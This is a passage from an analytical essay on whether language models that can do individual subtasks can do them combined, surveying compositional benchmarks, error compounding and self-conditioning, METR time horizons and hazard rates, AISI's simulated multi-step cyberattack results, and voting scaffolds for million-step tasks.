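Each model had eight attempts at each step and each whole problem, and one correct attempt counted as a success. On 33% to 48% of the problems, depending on the model, it solved every step that was tested separately but never solved the whole problem, even when given all the intermediate answers. Errors multiplying over those steps can't explain this, because the model didn't need to get the steps right itself.

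These percentages may not be typical, because Wang and colleagues selected problems that a small Qwen model failed as a whole but whose steps it could solve. A review by GPT-5.5 also attributed 22–29% of each model's failures of this kind to errors in grading or formatting, such as a right answer that the scoring software couldn't read. Without those failures, the percentages range from 24% to 37%. Wang and colleagues then gave a different small model the problems from 18 failures they had judged genuine, along with all the intermediate answers, and it solved 16 of them at least once. Five of the 18 turned out to have faulty reference answers.

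It is also questionable to say that the models could do every part, because Wang and colleagues didn't test the last step alone, since its answer is the answer to the whole problem. A model that has all the intermediate results and still fails is failing either at this step or at something missing from the list of steps. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that some of the lists omit a step. Whether such a model can do all the parts therefore depends on whether we count combining them as one of the parts.

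Still, in at least one very clear case, Qwen3-8B solved both steps of a problem in all eight attempts, then failed the whole problem in all eight attempts even with both answers supplied. With the same help, gpt-oss-20b solved the whole problem six times out of eight, so it wasn't impossible.

### Several unrelated problems at once

If the parts of a combined task don't depend on each other, a model can't fail by carrying a result over incorrectly. In *REST*, Pan, Pei and colleagues (2025) combined several questions from the same benchmark into one prompt and told the model to answer them one by one. They did this with seven benchmarks and 34 models, and every question appeared once in each position. They reported how many individual questions each model got right, not how often it got a whole set right. Errors therefore don't compound in these scores, and a drop means that the questions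 interfere with each other.

How big the drop is depends greatly on the questions. DeepSeek-R1 got 96.2% of GSM8K problems right whether it had one at a time or several. On AIME 2024, a much harder competition, it fell from 81.7% to 52.5%. Nor can we predict the drop from a model's score on single questions, as four models show on MATH500, a set of 500 problems from MATH:

| Model | One question | Several questions |
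|---|---|---|
| AReaL-boba-RL-7B | 95.0% | 60.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 94.6% | 89.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 93.0% | 66.8% |
| Efficient-R1-7B | 88.2% | 76.4% |

The second column is an average over prompts with three, five, seven and nine questions. AReaL-boba-RL-7B scores highest of the four models on single questions but lowest on prompts with several. It is DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B with further training in reasoning, which raised the score on single questions by two points and lowered the score on several by six. Efficient-R1-7B was trained with rewards for shorter reasoning, which seems to leave more room for the later questions.

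Models that did badly tended to spend too long on the first question. They generally got later questions right less often, and did better when the easy ones came first. DeepSeek-R1 sometimes never considered some of the questions. Smaller models were more likely to repeat themselves endlessly or reach the token limit. Raising that limit from 32,000 to 128,000 tokens made almost no difference, so running out of tokens doesn't fully explain the poor performance.

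Pan and colleagues used essentially one prompt throughout, so we can't tell from their results how much a better prompt would help. A model that skips questions might get fewer wrong if the prompt told it to check that it had answered them all. The harm from a long first answer may be harder to remove by changing the prompt.

### Many instructions for one reply

Tests with many instructions resemble the travel agency's bookings more closely, because one reply has to satisfy several requirements. *When Instructions Multiply* (Harada, Yamazaki and colleagues, 2025) tested models on writing text that met up to ten requirements, such as including a keyword or ending with a particular phrase, and on writing short programs that followed up to six style rules. The researchers chose requirements that can all be met together and checked each with a program.

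They then made two predictions of how often a model would meet every requirement in a reply. One multiplied the rates at which it met each requirement alone. The other multiplied the rates at which it met each one when the others were also there. The average errors for six models, in percentage points, were:

| Rates multiplied | Writing, 5 requirements | Writing, 10 | Programs, 3 | Programs, 6 |
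|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 21 | 34 | 15 | 31 |
| With the others | 4 | 2 | 5 | 1 |

This separates two causes that most experiments don't distinguish. The second prediction works well, so failures within a reply must be close to independent, and the success rates for the requirements multiply. The first prediction fails because the models met each requirement less often when there were others. Gemini 1.5 Pro kept its lines of code under the maximum length 99% of the time when that was the only style rule, but 20% of the time when there were five more. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the rate fell from 97% to 2%. One of the other rules was to include a licence notice, which may have caused the long lines, though Harada and colleagues don't say so.

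The more accurate prediction isn't much use as a forecast, because it relies on rates we can only get by testing the requirements together. Harada and colleagues had more success forecasting large combinations from smaller ones. They fitted a curve to each model's results, using only the number of requirements as a predictor. The curve's average error at ten requirements was 15 points when fitted to results for up to five requirements, and 3 points when fitted to results for up to nine.

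(The scoring matters here too. With five requirements, a program found that 57.4% of replies met all of them. GPT-4o, acting as the judge, passed 81.5%.)

In *How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?*, Jaroslawicz, Whiting and colleagues (2025) gave 20 models up to 500 requirements, each to include a particular keyword in a business report. With all 500, the best model reached only 68% accuracy. This kind of score is usually the share of requirements met, a much more lenient measure than the share of reports that meet every requirement. Even a model that included each keyword 99% of the time, independently of the others, would include all 500 in fewer than one report in a hundred.

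Newer models appear to be much better at this. Arize's *Models got an order of magnitude better at following instructions* describes a repeat of the test with 2026 models and reaches the conclusion in its title. Arize sells software for monitoring language models, so an independent repeat would be welcome. But the direction of the result is believable, because Harada and colleagues had already found that reasoning models did better than others, and that DeepSeek-R1 went through the requirements one at a time as it planned its reply.

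Vasileva, in *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, writes that performance declines with "phase transitions" as constraints are added, which suggests that the decline can be sudden. If a model met each constraint at the same fixed rate and its failures were independent, each added constraint would reduce the rate of meeting all of them by the same proportion. A sudden drop would therefore be a sign that the constraints interfere with one another, in addition to the expected effect of multiplied error.

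### When the whole does better

Some combined scores are higher than the product of the separate scores. In the clearest case, reported by Xu and colleagues, Llama 2 13B scored 77% on capitalizing words and 100% on adding one to numbers, but 100% on doing both when the examples combined them. The product is 77%, which is also the highest combined score the model could have reached at its separate rates. It must therefore have capitalized words more reliably in the combined task.

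The separate test most likely underestimated the model's ability to capitalize. Larger and smaller Llama 2 models scored 98% or more on the same test, so the 77% score probably had more to do with that prompt than with any difficulty in producing capital letters. A combined test can elicit an ability better than a test of that ability alone.

In *REST*, a few models also answered a higher share of questions correctly when given several at once. Gemini 2.5 Flash went from 89.2% to 91.3% on GSM8K, and one 7B model went from 33.8% to 35.5% on GPQA Diamond. These gains are small and rare, so they may be due to chance.

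### Training models to combine skills

If a model has two skills but can't combine them, further training may help. Yuan, Chen and colleagues studied this in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* (2025), using reinforcement learning, in which a model tries problems and training strengthens whatever led to right answers. The test task was to predict the result of transforming a string of characters. They conclude that a model that can already work out $f(x)$ and $g(x)$ can learn to work out $f(g(x))$, and that this is a new skill rather than one the model already had.

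*Composition-RL* (2026) reports that models trained on pairs of math problems, where the second problem needs the answer to the first, did better on chains of three problems than models trained on the original problems one at a time. The reward for a pair depends only on the final answer, but a model usually can't reach it without getting the first answer right, so it learns to solve both problems.

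But *Select and Improve* (2026) found a case in which reinforcement learning didn't help. The problems were chains of calculations in a finite field, which is a number system with finitely many elements. One model had seen two-part chains in its earlier training, and another had seen only single problems, though it had the skills for each part. Both were then trained with reinforcement learning on chains of three to five parts, and only the model that had already seen two-part chains improved. *Select and Improve* acknowledges that this is in tension with the results of Yuan and colleagues.

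Perhaps a model that has read a lot of ordinary text and code has already seen many functions inside other functions, which gives reinforcement learning something to build on, though this is only a guess. Both models in the experiment can do the separate tasks, but only one learns to do the combined task. Separate scores may therefore be a poor guide to how a model will do on the combined task after training, as well as before it.

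Training a model on subtasks can make it worse at the combined task. When Hosseini and colleagues trained Gemma 2 27B on single GSM8K problems, its scores on single problems and on pairs of problems both rose for the first 100 steps. By 400 steps, its score on single problems was still rising, but its score on pairs had fallen.

### How to isolate prompt conflict

None of these experiments measures how much of the gap between separate and combined scores is due to the lack of a common prompt. To measure that, we would have to find the best prompt for each part and the best single prompt for both, then compare the scores. Most of the experiments use one format for the parts and a very similar one for the whole. Liu, Xu and colleagues come closest, but they varied only the examples in the prompt.

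The travel agency's imaginary scores show how to split up a gap. On whole bookings, the merged prompt r got 0.60 of the totals and 0.65 of the summaries right. Suppose that it got both right in 0.42 of them. The gap between this and the product of the best scores has three parts:

| Comparison | Calculation | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| Best prompts against the merged prompt, tasks alone | 0.75 × 0.70 − 0.95 × 0.90 | −0.330 |
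| Tasks alone against tasks together, merged prompt | 0.60 × 0.65 − 0.75 × 0.70 | −0.135 |
| Independent failures against actual failures | 0.42 − 0.60 × 0.65 | +0.030 |
| Total | 0.42 − 0.95 × 0.90 | −0.435 |

The first difference is how much performance drops when the tasks share a prompt, the second is how much it drops when the model does them together, and the third shows how the failures overlap. Hosseini and colleagues used a single measure, which would have given them only the total. Harada and colleagues measured enough to find the second and third. Nobody seems to have measured the first, the one that depends on prompt conflict.

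An experiment on this question could use the two tasks for which GPT-4o seemed to need different prompts, judging strings from an artificial grammar and spotting contradictions. It would start with a separate search for the best prompt for each task, and a third search for a shared prompt that maximizes the lower of its two task scores. Each search should have the same starting prompts and the same number of tries. Otherwise, the shared prompt might do worse only because it was searched for less thoroughly. The shared prompt could contain conditional instructions, as long as its text stayed the same for every item.

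The researchers would then take new items and try all three prompts on each task alone and on pairs, scoring both halves. Using the same items alone and in pairs would rule out one set being harder. With 1,000 items for each task, a score near 80% has a standard error of about 1.3 points, so it would be obvious if a conflict lowered scores by ten points, but not if it lowered them by one. It would also help to include some pairs in which the model sees both items but has to answer only one. If it does badly on these too, the extra text is lowering its accuracy even when it doesn't have to do the other task.

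The search might still miss a good shared prompt. Researchers can check this by running the same search on other pairs of tasks for which they already know a prompt that works for both, leaving that prompt out of the starting set. A failure on the grammar and logic tasks is very weak evidence of a real conflict if the search also fails on these pairs, but much better evidence if it nearly always succeeds on them.

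## What follows for long tasks with many steps?

In a long task, the order of the steps matters throughout, because each step changes the conditions under which the model attempts the next. In the cases discussed so far, order mattered only when one problem needed the answer to another.

Suppose the travel agency asks a model to arrange a whole trip, which takes 32 steps from reading the customer's email to sending the itinerary. An early step can change the state of the world. For example, if the model buys a non-refundable ticket for the wrong day, there may be no money left for the right trip, however well the model chooses hotels. Each step also changes the prompt, because scaffolds usually send the model a record of what it has done so far along with its instructions. By step 20, the prompt may contain search results, sums and mistakes from the previous 19 steps, much of it written by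 the model itself.

A tester who finds that the model can choose a hotel has probably given it a short prompt with only the relevant facts. The model doesn't get that prompt at step 20 of a long task, so it may be unable to do something there that it can do from a fresh start.

### How small error rates add up

Suppose that all 32 steps have to go right, and that the model gets each one right 99% of the time, regardless of what came before. Its success rate for whole trips is:

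$$0.99^{32} \approx 0.72$$

More than a quarter of trips go wrong, though no step fails more than 1 time in 100. Now suppose that the 99% figures come from testing each step with the prompt that suits it best. In use, the model has one standing prompt, which stays at the top of the text for the whole trip. It suits the 16 steps that involve prices and timetables, but lowers the success rate to 95% on the other 16, which involve writing to hotels and airlines. Then the rate for whole trips is:

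$$0.99^{16} \times 0.95^{16} \approx 0.37$$

A four-point drop on half the steps has roughly halved the number of successful trips. At a 95% threshold, the model still has shared-prompt ability for all 32 steps, but it would need a success rate of about 99.3% on each step to complete 80% of trips.

Multiplying doesn't require the steps to be independent, as long as one multiplies the right rates. If $S_i$ means that step $i$ goes right, then for any task in which every step has to go right:

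$$P(\text{all } n \text{ steps}) = P(S_1) \times P(S_2 \mid S_1) \times \dots \times P(S_n \mid S_1, \dots, S_{n-1})$$

The last factor is how often the model gets the final step right after getting every earlier step right. Testing the final step from a fresh start doesn't measure this.

Requiring every step to go right is also often too strict, because a model can notice and repair its mistakes. Suppose the model gets each step wrong 5% of the time, but catches four out of five mistakes before they do any harm. Each step then has only a 1% chance of spoiling the trip, and the model completes 72% of trips. Without the repairs, it would complete only 19%. How much a model can repair depends on the task, since it can correct a sum but may not be able to get a refund on a ticket.

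### Errors that breed errors

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, tested whether models can keep up a very easy task over many turns. The prompt contained a list of five-letter words, each with a number between −99 and 99. In each turn the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The task required no planning and no recall of facts from training. The prompt had the models give each total without reasoning first.

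All but the two smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn. Yet even the best of this group, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake in more than half of its runs within 15 turns. At a constant success rate of 99% per turn, it would have taken 69 turns for half of the runs to contain a mistake. Models were also much more accurate when only looking up numbers or only adding them than when doing both.

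The success rate per turn fell as the runs went on. This might have been because the prompt was getting longer, or because it was filling up with the model's mistakes. To separate the two effects, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the record of earlier turns to contain a chosen proportion of wrong totals, then measured accuracy at turn 100. With an error-free record, the smaller models still did worse than at the start, so length alone did some harm, but very large models such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 were nearly perfect. The more errors the record contained, the worse the models did, including the very large ones. Sinha and colleagues call this "self-conditioning", and suggest that a model trained to predict the most likely continuation of a text will continue a text full of mistakes with more mistakes.

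Self-conditioning can't explain the first mistake in a run, because the record contains no earlier errors. If one mistake is enough to fail the task, later steps don't affect the result. Suppose a model gets each step right 99% of the time until it makes a mistake, and 90% of the time from then on. It completes 72% of 32-step tasks without a mistake. But multiplying the average success rates at each of the 32 steps, taken over all runs, would predict only 48%, because the averages include steps from runs that had already failed. Self-conditioning mainly does harm in tasks that allow repairs, because a model that has made one mistake is then more likely to make another than to fix the first.

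Models that reason before each answer seem to avoid the problem. With reasoning switched on, Qwen3 models kept the same accuracy at turn 100 even when every earlier total in the record was wrong. This may be because their reasoning didn't refer back to the earlier answers. For models without such reasoning, removing the earlier turns from the prompt helped, but asking them to check their answers didn't fully solve the problem.

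Sinha and colleagues draw an optimistic conclusion from the arithmetic of long tasks. If a model has the same success rate $p$ at every step, and never corrects a mistake, the number of steps it can complete with probability $s$ is about:

$$H_s = \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}$$

At $s = 0.5$, a model with 99% accuracy per step can complete 69 steps, and one with 99.9% can complete 693. The improvement would look negligible on a test of single steps. Sinha and colleagues offer the formula only as an illustration, since their experiments show that per-step accuracy doesn't stay constant.

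They also measured how many numbers a model could add up in one reply with a success rate of at least 80%. When they had to answer directly, even the very large models couldn't manage more than six. With reasoning, Claude 4 Sonnet managed 432 and GPT-5 managed 2,176. If GPT-5's error rate were constant, that would mean about one mistake in 10,000 additions. These results come from counting correct final totals, so they don't depend on the formula, but they do depend on the task. Sinha and colleagues describe success at it as necessary but not sufficient for long real-world tasks, in which a model has many possible actions and often more than one correct plan. They found self-conditioning in more realistic tests too, including one where a model shops on a simulated website.

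### Testing the whole task

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, tests them on whole tasks rather than individual steps. It gives software tasks to agents, which are models working through a scaffold, and times people doing the same tasks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines an agent's 50% time horizon as the task length, measured by how long people take, at which the agent is predicted to succeed half the time. According to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, each model attempts each task about eight times, and METR fits a curve relating success to the logarithm of the human time.

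Scoring a model on the whole task avoids having to infer its performance from its results on separate steps. If a prompt kept throughout the task suits only half the steps, or the model's mistakes lead to more mistakes, or it corrects most of them, the score already reflects that.

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, raises a puzzle about the horizon, though. If an agent can do a task that takes a person eight hours, why can't it do one that takes sixteen, which looks like two eight-hour tasks in a row?

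Ord's answer is that an agent may have a constant hazard rate, meaning the same chance of failing in each minute of human working time. Its success rate then decays like a radioactive isotope, with the 50% horizon $h$ as its half-life:

$$S(t) = 2^{-t/h}$$

An agent with a 50% chance of doing Monday's work and an independent 50% chance of doing Tuesday's has only a 25% chance of doing both. So agglomeration fails even when both days' work is of the same kind and the same prompt suits both.

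If the failure rate is constant throughout a task, the 80% horizon should be about a third of the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon about a seventieth. METR had estimated Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 50% horizon at 59 minutes and its 80% horizon at 15 minutes, or about a quarter as long, which Ord considered close enough given the noise. He took the fit as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many subtasks, that failing any of them fails the task, and that agents of the time were poor at recovering from mistakes. People seemed to do better on long tasks than a constant rate would predict. They completed about half of the tasks that took an hour and a half, so they should have completed about 6% of twelve-hour tasks, but they completed more than 20%.

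Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, gave up the hypothesis in February 2026. Gus Hamilton had fitted a more flexible curve to METR's data, with an extra number $k$ for how the hazard changes. At $k = 1$ it is constant, below 1 it falls, and above 1 it rises. Every agent came out below 1, mostly around 0.6, and people came out at about 0.37. The difference is largest far from the 50% horizon:

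| Length of task | Success, constant hazard | Success, k = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| A quarter of the 50% horizon | 84% | 74% |
| The 50% horizon | 50% | 50% |
| Twice the 50% horizon | 25% | 35% |
| Four times the 50% horizon | 6% | 20% |

The curve compares different tasks at each length, so it doesn't show that an agent becomes less likely to fail after surviving the first few hours. Suppose that half of all tasks are easy, with a 90% chance of getting through each hour, and the other half are hard, with a 50% chance. The agent will complete 70% of one-hour tasks, 53% of two-hour tasks and 36% of four-hour tasks. A constant hazard that gave 70% at one hour would give only 49% at two hours and 24% at four. The hazard therefore appears to fall, even though it is constant within every task, because the easy tasks account for nearly all the successes at four hours.

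Ord mentioned this possibility in a 2025 footnote. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves more generally that neither standard kind of curve, however accurately measured, can rule out a hazard that rises within each task. Running an agent repeatedly on the same tasks provides some of the missing information. Suppose an agent succeeds in half of its runs on one-hour tasks. If each run has an independent 50% chance of success, the agent will succeed twice in a row on a quarter of the tasks. If it always succeeds on half of the tasks and always fails on the rest, it will succeed twice in a row on half of them.

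Using METR's repeated runs, Zhao finds no convincing sign of a falling hazard in any model. For five leading models in the older of two data sets, the estimates point to a rising hazard. In the newer set, the evidence for a rise depends on where the human times came from, and it disappears for all ten leading models when Zhao uses only tasks that METR timed people doing. The analysis also assumes that a long task behaves like a shorter one that carries on. Nobody can check this from METR's data because no task appears at two lengths. It is therefore still unclear whether agents get more or less likely to fail as a task goes on.

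Zhao cites *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026), which found that when a model attempts a task several times, the runs all have the same result in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% if they were independent. A model with a 50% horizon of two hours will therefore do many two-hour tasks nearly every time and others almost never, rather than having an even chance on each. With a reliability threshold of 80% for each task, it can do the first group but not the second, at least with that scaffold, and we can't tell from the horizon which tasks are in which group.

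### What a time horizon leaves open

A model's horizon depends on the success rate required. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's is 59 minutes at 50% and 15 minutes at 80%. METR publishes horizons at both rates, but they aren't separate measurements. METR (2026) points out that both come from one curve with two adjustable numbers, so a model's 80% horizon may go down if the model gets better at tasks it rarely completes. The agency might want 99%, where the horizon depends heavily on the choice of curve. Ord notes that Hamilton's curve gives a 99% horizon one twentieth as long as METR's curve does, and that the data don't clearly favour either one.

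The time horizon also depends as much on the scaffold as on the model. Epoch AI reports that METR used its standard scaffold for most models, with slight changes for o1 and o1-preview. A better scaffold might lengthen a model's horizon considerably, given how much a different one raised GPT-6 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3.

Human working time is also a rough measure of difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian found that, for AI models, tasks that take people 2 minutes are hardly easier than tasks that take 30, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is a much smaller achievement than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) tested how errors in the human times affect the results. The horizons' doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would change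 the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3, and accounting for people's failed attempts raised them by 28–47%. The estimates also depend on the choice of tasks. When METR (2026) revised its task set in January, GPT-5's estimated horizon rose by 55%, while the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%.

The most serious limitation is the shortage of very long tasks. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) says that the tasks behind the original horizons mostly took people eight hours or less. A horizon of several days would therefore have depended on extrapolating the curve beyond the lengths at which METR had many tasks. The latest update, from November, is *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026),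 which summarizes an article in MIT Technology Review, says that METR has added far longer tasks and some open-ended ones. Models are still improving exponentially on tasks whose results a program can check. But when METR asked them to design new evaluations for AI, its researchers considered none of them useful.

Companies now publish some figures for their own work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that in October 2026 its agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight hours. In March the figures were 23% and 13%. These are also success rates for whole tasks. At a constant hazard rate, doubling the length of a task should square the success rate, so 46% should have become about 21%. The decline was smaller, perhaps because the tasks were a mixture of easy and hard ones, as in the example above.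 Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing code for running finished models.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses OpenAI's data to argue that METR's horizons greatly overestimate what agents can do in real work, which is messier than benchmark tasks. He objects that success on one kind of whole task may not carry over to another kind, and OpenAI's figures support him on that. He does not accuse METR of inferring success on whole tasks from success on their parts.

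### Counting both steps and completions

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reports both how many steps a model completes in a simulated cyberattack and how often it finishes, which testers rarely do. AISI already had models attempt short hacking puzzles, but it notes that even the hardest of these test only particular skills in isolation, while a real attack requires chaining dozens of steps together. So it built "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network.

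In the April 2026 results, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview solved 73% of the expert-level puzzles. Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows "unprecedented" attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute* reports that the model completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps on the network, and all 32 in three of ten attempts.

Neither figure can be worked out from the other. The average would also be 22 steps if all ten attempts had stopped at step 22, or if six had finished and four had stopped at step 7. Together, the two figures imply that the seven unfinished attempts got through about 18 steps on average. If the model had the same success rate at every step, it would need a rate of about 97.6% to average 22 steps, and it would then finish 46% of the time. Three completions in ten attempts is compatible with that, because the sample is so small, but it is also compatible with a few steps being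 much harder than the others.

Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 71.4% on the separate expert-level tasks, and Mythos Preview scored 68.6%. But GPT-5.5 finished the network attack less often than Mythos Preview, in only two of ten attempts. These differences are small enough to be luck. Still, the models' scores on the separate tasks gave no reason to expect Mythos Preview to finish more often.

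In May, AISI reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had finished The Last Ones in six of ten attempts, and GPT-5.5 in three. Six might not be a real improvement on three, since with so few attempts the true rate could be anywhere from about 26% to 88%. But the newer version also finished a second network, "Cooling Tower", in three of ten attempts, and no model had finished it before.

None of these results comes near a reliability threshold of 80%. Whether that is reassuring depends on the user. A 30% success rate is useless to a company that wants a task done once, but an attacker who can try ten times, with the same 30% chance each time, has a 97% chance of succeeding at least once, provided that a failed attempt doesn't alert the defenders.

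### Which claims rest on whole tasks?

Many statements about long tasks sound alike but have very different support:

| Claim | What supports it |
|---|---|
| A model finished a 32-step simulated attack in 6 of 10 attempts | Whole runs of that task |
| An agent completes half of all two-hour software tasks | Whole runs of many tasks, and a curve fitted to them |
| An agent completes 99% of tasks up to some length | The same curve, at a point where rival curves disagree |
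| Agents will complete month-long tasks by some date | A trend, extended past the tasks in the test |
| A model that gets each of 32 steps right 99% of the time will finish 72% of the time | Multiplication, with rates from separate tests |

Only the last claim infers a whole from its parts. The third and fourth extrapolate from shorter tasks to longer ones or to higher reliability, which carries a similar risk. Success on a one-day task doesn't show that an agent can continue from the state and text produced on the first day.

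A more direct test would use the same task at several lengths, as Zhao proposes, to find out whether the hazard rises or falls. The agency could have its model run the first 8 steps of a trip, then the first 16, then all 32, many times each. It could also start runs at step 17, some with a correct record of the first 16 steps in the prompt and others with only the facts needed to continue. If the model finished more often with only the facts than with the full record, the text of the earlier steps would be hurting its performance. If it did equally well with both, but worse in runs where it had done the first 16 steps itself, the likelier cause would be its own earlier mistakes.

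## Can switching prompts between subtasks restore the combined ability?

A scaffold can restore much of the combined ability by giving each subtask the prompt that suits it. In the billing example, one run of the model could add up the column and show its working, and a second could copy out only the final number. If the first run is right 95% of the time and the second copies correctly 99% of the time, the billing program gets a usable answer about 94% of the time, compared with 30% when a single prompt asks for just the number.

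Billing is an easy case because it is obvious where to divide the work and what to pass to the next subtask. The travel agency's bookings are a harder case.

### What the scaffold has to get right

The manager hoped that doing the totals under prompt p and the summaries under prompt q would give a success rate of 0.855 on whole bookings. To reach that rate, the scaffold must split each booking, choose a prompt for each half, give each run the information it needs, and check the result. Errors at any of these steps can lower the success rate.

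Some lines belong to both halves, such as "Tuesday: boat to Capri, €40", which gives a price and is also part of the itinerary. Suppose the scaffold ruins 5% of bookings by splitting them in the wrong place.

It then has to recognize which task each half contains. If it picks the right prompt for 90% of halves, the rates fall to 0.895 for totals and 0.84 for summaries, because each prompt does badly on the other's task.

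Another loss, easy to overlook, occurs when a run lacks a fact it needs. The price list gives prices per person, but the number of travellers, three, is only in the itinerary. A run given only the price list therefore can't multiply by three, as a run given the whole booking could. Suppose a missing fact like this spoils another 5% of bookings.

Finally, another run checks the reply and sends it back once if it finds a fault. Suppose it catches two thirds of the bad replies and wrongly rejects 5% of the good ones. If every second attempt were as likely to succeed as a first, 81% of bookings would now come out right. The figure is 78% if retries can't repair bad splits or missing facts. For example, adding up the same incomplete price list again will give the same wrong total.

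| After this stage | Whole bookings right |
|---|---|
| Each half under its own prompt, nothing lost | 0.855 |
| Splitting | 0.81 |
| Choosing the prompts | 0.71 |
| Passing on facts | 0.68 |
| Checking, with one retry | 0.78 |

All these rates are invented. With the merged prompt r, the model got 0.42 of whole bookings right in a single run. The scaffold does much better, but it uses several runs per booking and still falls short of a threshold of 0.8, which the two best scores seemed to exceed comfortably.

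### Two agents in place of one

Coalition logic, which Marc Pauly introduced in 2002, deals with what groups can bring about. The woman with two errands could get to either the bank or the post office before five, but she couldn't be sure of getting to both. If a friend takes the other road, they can be sure of reaching both places between them.

The general principle is called superadditivity. As *A Logic of Inability* (2026) explains, if two groups with no members in common can separately ensure two things, then together they can ensure both:

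$$\text{Can}_G(A) \land \text{Can}_H(B) \;\to\; \text{Can}_{G \cup H}(A \land B) \qquad \text{if } G \cap H = \varnothing$$

The principle holds because a group can ensure A if its members can choose actions that lead to A whatever everyone else does, including the other group. So if G acts to ensure A while H acts to ensure B, both come about. The two groups can always make these choices together, because a group's options are all the combinations of its members' options, as *Value Coalition Logic* (2026) sets out. But if the same woman belonged to both groups, she might have to take both roads at once. When she is the only member of each group, the principle without the condition that the groups share no members is simply agglomeration, which fails.

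Each guarantee must also hold whatever the other group does. If the woman and her friend share a car, she can drive to the bank only if he hasn't taken the car to the post office. She can't guarantee on her own that she'll get there, so the principle doesn't apply.

These logicians were writing about players in games, so applying their principle to prompts extends it. Two runs of one model can count as separate players because the choice of prompt for one run doesn't limit the choice for the other. One run can therefore use p and the other q, though each run gets only one of the two prompts.

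Switching prompts can remove a conflict between the prompts but not one between the tasks, because two runs still can't ensure incompatible results. Another axiom of coalition logic is that no group can ensure a contradiction. Together with superadditivity, this implies that if one group can ensure A, no separate group can ensure that A is false. So no pair of runs can make the same reply both entirely French and entirely English.

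The runs also stop being independent players if they edit the same file, draw on the same limited budget, or need each other's results. In the billing example, the second run only copies the number it gets, so it can't ensure that the number is correct regardless of what the first run does. Real runs succeed only at some rate, so two runs that each reach the threshold may fall below it when both must succeed.

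### A million steps without a mistake

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) reports the most striking success for splitting. The task was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which one moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, using a third peg as a spare, one disk at a time and without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, this takes 2<sup>20</sup> − 1 = 1,048,575 moves. Leading models that had to produce the whole sequence themselves did well with up to five or six disks but failed almost completely with more.

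Meyerson and colleagues made a separate call for every move to GPT-4.1 mini, a small model that doesn't reason at length before answering. Each prompt contained a strategy for the puzzle, the current position and the previous move. The model replied with the next move and the resulting position, and the scaffold put these into the next prompt. No call received the full record of earlier moves, so old mistakes couldn't build up in the prompt as they did in Sinha and colleagues' tests of running totals.

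The scaffold also took votes. For each move, it kept asking until one answer was three votes ahead of every other. It threw out replies that were badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens, because these were more often wrong. Suppose the model gives the right answer with probability $p$ at each step, and otherwise always gives the same wrong one. With a required lead of $k$ votes, the chance of getting all $s$ steps right is:

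$$\left(1 + \left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^{k}\right)^{-s}$$

At 99% accuracy per step, a model without voting has practically no chance of getting through a million steps. If an answer must lead by three votes to be accepted, the chance rises to 34%, and a required lead of four raises it to 99%. GPT-4.1 mini was more than 99% accurate per step, and in the actual run it completed the puzzle without an error using a required lead of three.

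Voting works only if the right answer is more likely than any wrong one at every step. It helps when mistakes are scattered, but if a model usually makes the same mistake at some step, that mistake usually wins the vote. For example, if the right answer has a 40% chance and one wrong answer has a 60% chance, requiring a lead of three votes lowers the chance of a right answer to 23%. Meyerson and colleagues tested 10,000 steps twice beforehand, and no step went wrong both times.

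Pushkin and Abbé (2026), in *LEAD*, found a puzzle where this condition fails. In Checkers Jumping, two blocks of pieces swap places on a line by sliding and jumping. It takes far fewer moves, but o4-mini got a few of them wrong more than half the time, even though the prompt explained the strategy:

| Method, with o4-mini | 11 pieces a side (143 moves) | 12 pieces a side (168 moves) |
|---|---|---|
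| One move per call | 14% | 0% |
| One move per call, with voting | 76% | 16% |
| Looking ahead when votes disagree | 100% | 56% |

In the last method, which is their own, whenever the single-move answers disagree, the scaffold prompts the model for eight moves at a time from both the current position and the previous one. It then counts votes for the current move across these plans. A wrong move may lead to an obvious contradiction a few moves later, which gives the model a chance to correct it.

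Pushkin and Abbé also noticed that GPT-5.2 could often make a hard move just after making an easier one correctly in the same reply, but failed when it had to start with the hard move. So the shortest prompt isn't always the best one for a step. Splitting a task into separate calls stops the model from seeing its earlier mistakes, but it also removes earlier successes that would have helped.

### Splitting at equal cost

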